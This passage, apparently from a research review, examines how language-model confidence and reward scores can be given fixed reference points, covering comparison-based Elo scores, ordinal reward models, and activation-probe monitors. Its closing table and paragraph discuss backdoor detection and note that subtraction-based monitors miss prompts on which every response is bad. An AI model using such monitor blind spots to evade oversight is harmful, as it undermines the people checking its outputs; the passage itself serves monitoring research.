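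The aim was to avoid the crude numbers that models give when they rate one thing in isolation. In earlier tests, GPT-4 gave a confidence of 0.9 on half of the questions. Girrbach and colleagues found similar bunching when models rated answers from 1 to 10. Two of those models gave even the less preferred answers an average of 7 to 8.

Shrivastava and colleagues measured a model's average accuracy as it declined more of the questions it was least sure about. Across five models and 14 sets of multiple-choice questions, using comparisons raised that accuracy by an average of 3.5 points over direct ratings and 1.7 points over combining repeated ratings. Llama 3.1 405B gained 6.1 points over direct ratings, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained only 1.1, and repeated ratings worked slightly better for it than comparisons.

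Much of the ranking probably reflects how hard the questions are. When GPT-4o compared questions without seeing its answers, the measure fell from 87.2 to 81.9, only 2.1 points below direct ratings with the answers visible. Such a ranking is useful for auditing or abstention, but it doesn't show that the scores can pick the right answer to a given question.

The scores have no fixed level either, because the last step rescales them so that the lowest in the collection becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. For example, a question with an Elo score of 1,100 in a collection that runs from 900 to 1,200 gets a confidence of 0.67. Adding one easy question with a score of 1,500 lowers its confidence to 0.33, although nothing about the first question has changed. Even if every answer in the collection is wrong, one of them still gets a confidence of 1.

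An operator could give the score a fixed reference point by keeping a permanent set of questions with known outcomes and comparing each new question with those. A mapping from scores to probabilities, fitted to the known outcomes, would then also apply to new questions. This would take several model calls per output. Shrivastava and colleagues didn't test it, and they deliberately left out calibration error.

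The comparisons have to come from a person, a language model or a probe trained on pairs from different prompts. Comparing a probe's own scores would only reproduce its original ranking, with all its offsets. For example, an output scored 0.8 would always rank above one scored 0.3.

Aggregated comparisons aren't always more accurate than direct scores. *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (2025) looked at pairs of texts for which a language model's direct scores disagreed with Bradley–Terry scores built from human comparisons. Four new annotators, who didn't know which method had produced which ranking, sided with the direct scores more often.

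Ordinal reward models combine comparisons with a fixed rating scale. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) has a model assign a probability to each possible rating of an answer. The chance that one answer beats another is the chance that a rating drawn for the first exceeds one drawn for the second. A fixed scale alone doesn't determine the absolute ratings, since ratings of 9 and 8 explain a preference as well as 3 and 2 do.

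The paper therefore labels answers as "good", "normal" or "bad" and trains the model to keep their ratings in the matching part of the scale. If ratings 1 to 3 are reserved for bad answers, the better of two bad answers can get a 3 but shouldn't get a 9. Only some of the training pairs need these labels.

Adding the labels raised average accuracy on three sets of preference benchmarks by 0.3 to 1.0 points. Those benchmarks test whether the better of two answers gets the higher rating, so they provide little evidence about whether the ratings have the right level. A suitable test would be to set a minimum rating in advance and measure how many bad answers to new prompts reach it.

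### What each reference point requires

| Reference point | Extra data | Demand it could meet | Evidence from activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other responses to the prompt | Several mostly acceptable responses per output | Fixed threshold | Ranking within problems |
| Known-good version | A reviewed earlier version | Fixed threshold for edits | Ranking of vulnerable and fixed code |
| Base model | The weights before fine-tuning, and normal traffic | Fixed threshold for added behaviour | Backdoor detection on simulated traffic |
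| Topic anchors | Acceptable examples on each topic | Fixed threshold, if topics explain most offsets | None |
| Outside option | Choices that include rejecting every answer | Fixed threshold, or probability of acceptance | None |
| Comparisons across prompts | 5 to 15 comparisons per output | Auditing | None |
| Ordinal ratings | Comparisons and some quality labels | Fixed threshold | None |

None of these studies tested a reference point for an activation probe on live traffic. The backdoor monitor came closest, with a cutoff set on simulated traffic, but it targets only behaviour that fine-tuning added. A convincing test for insecure code or false answers would have to include prompts on which every response is bad, because subtraction hides those cases.
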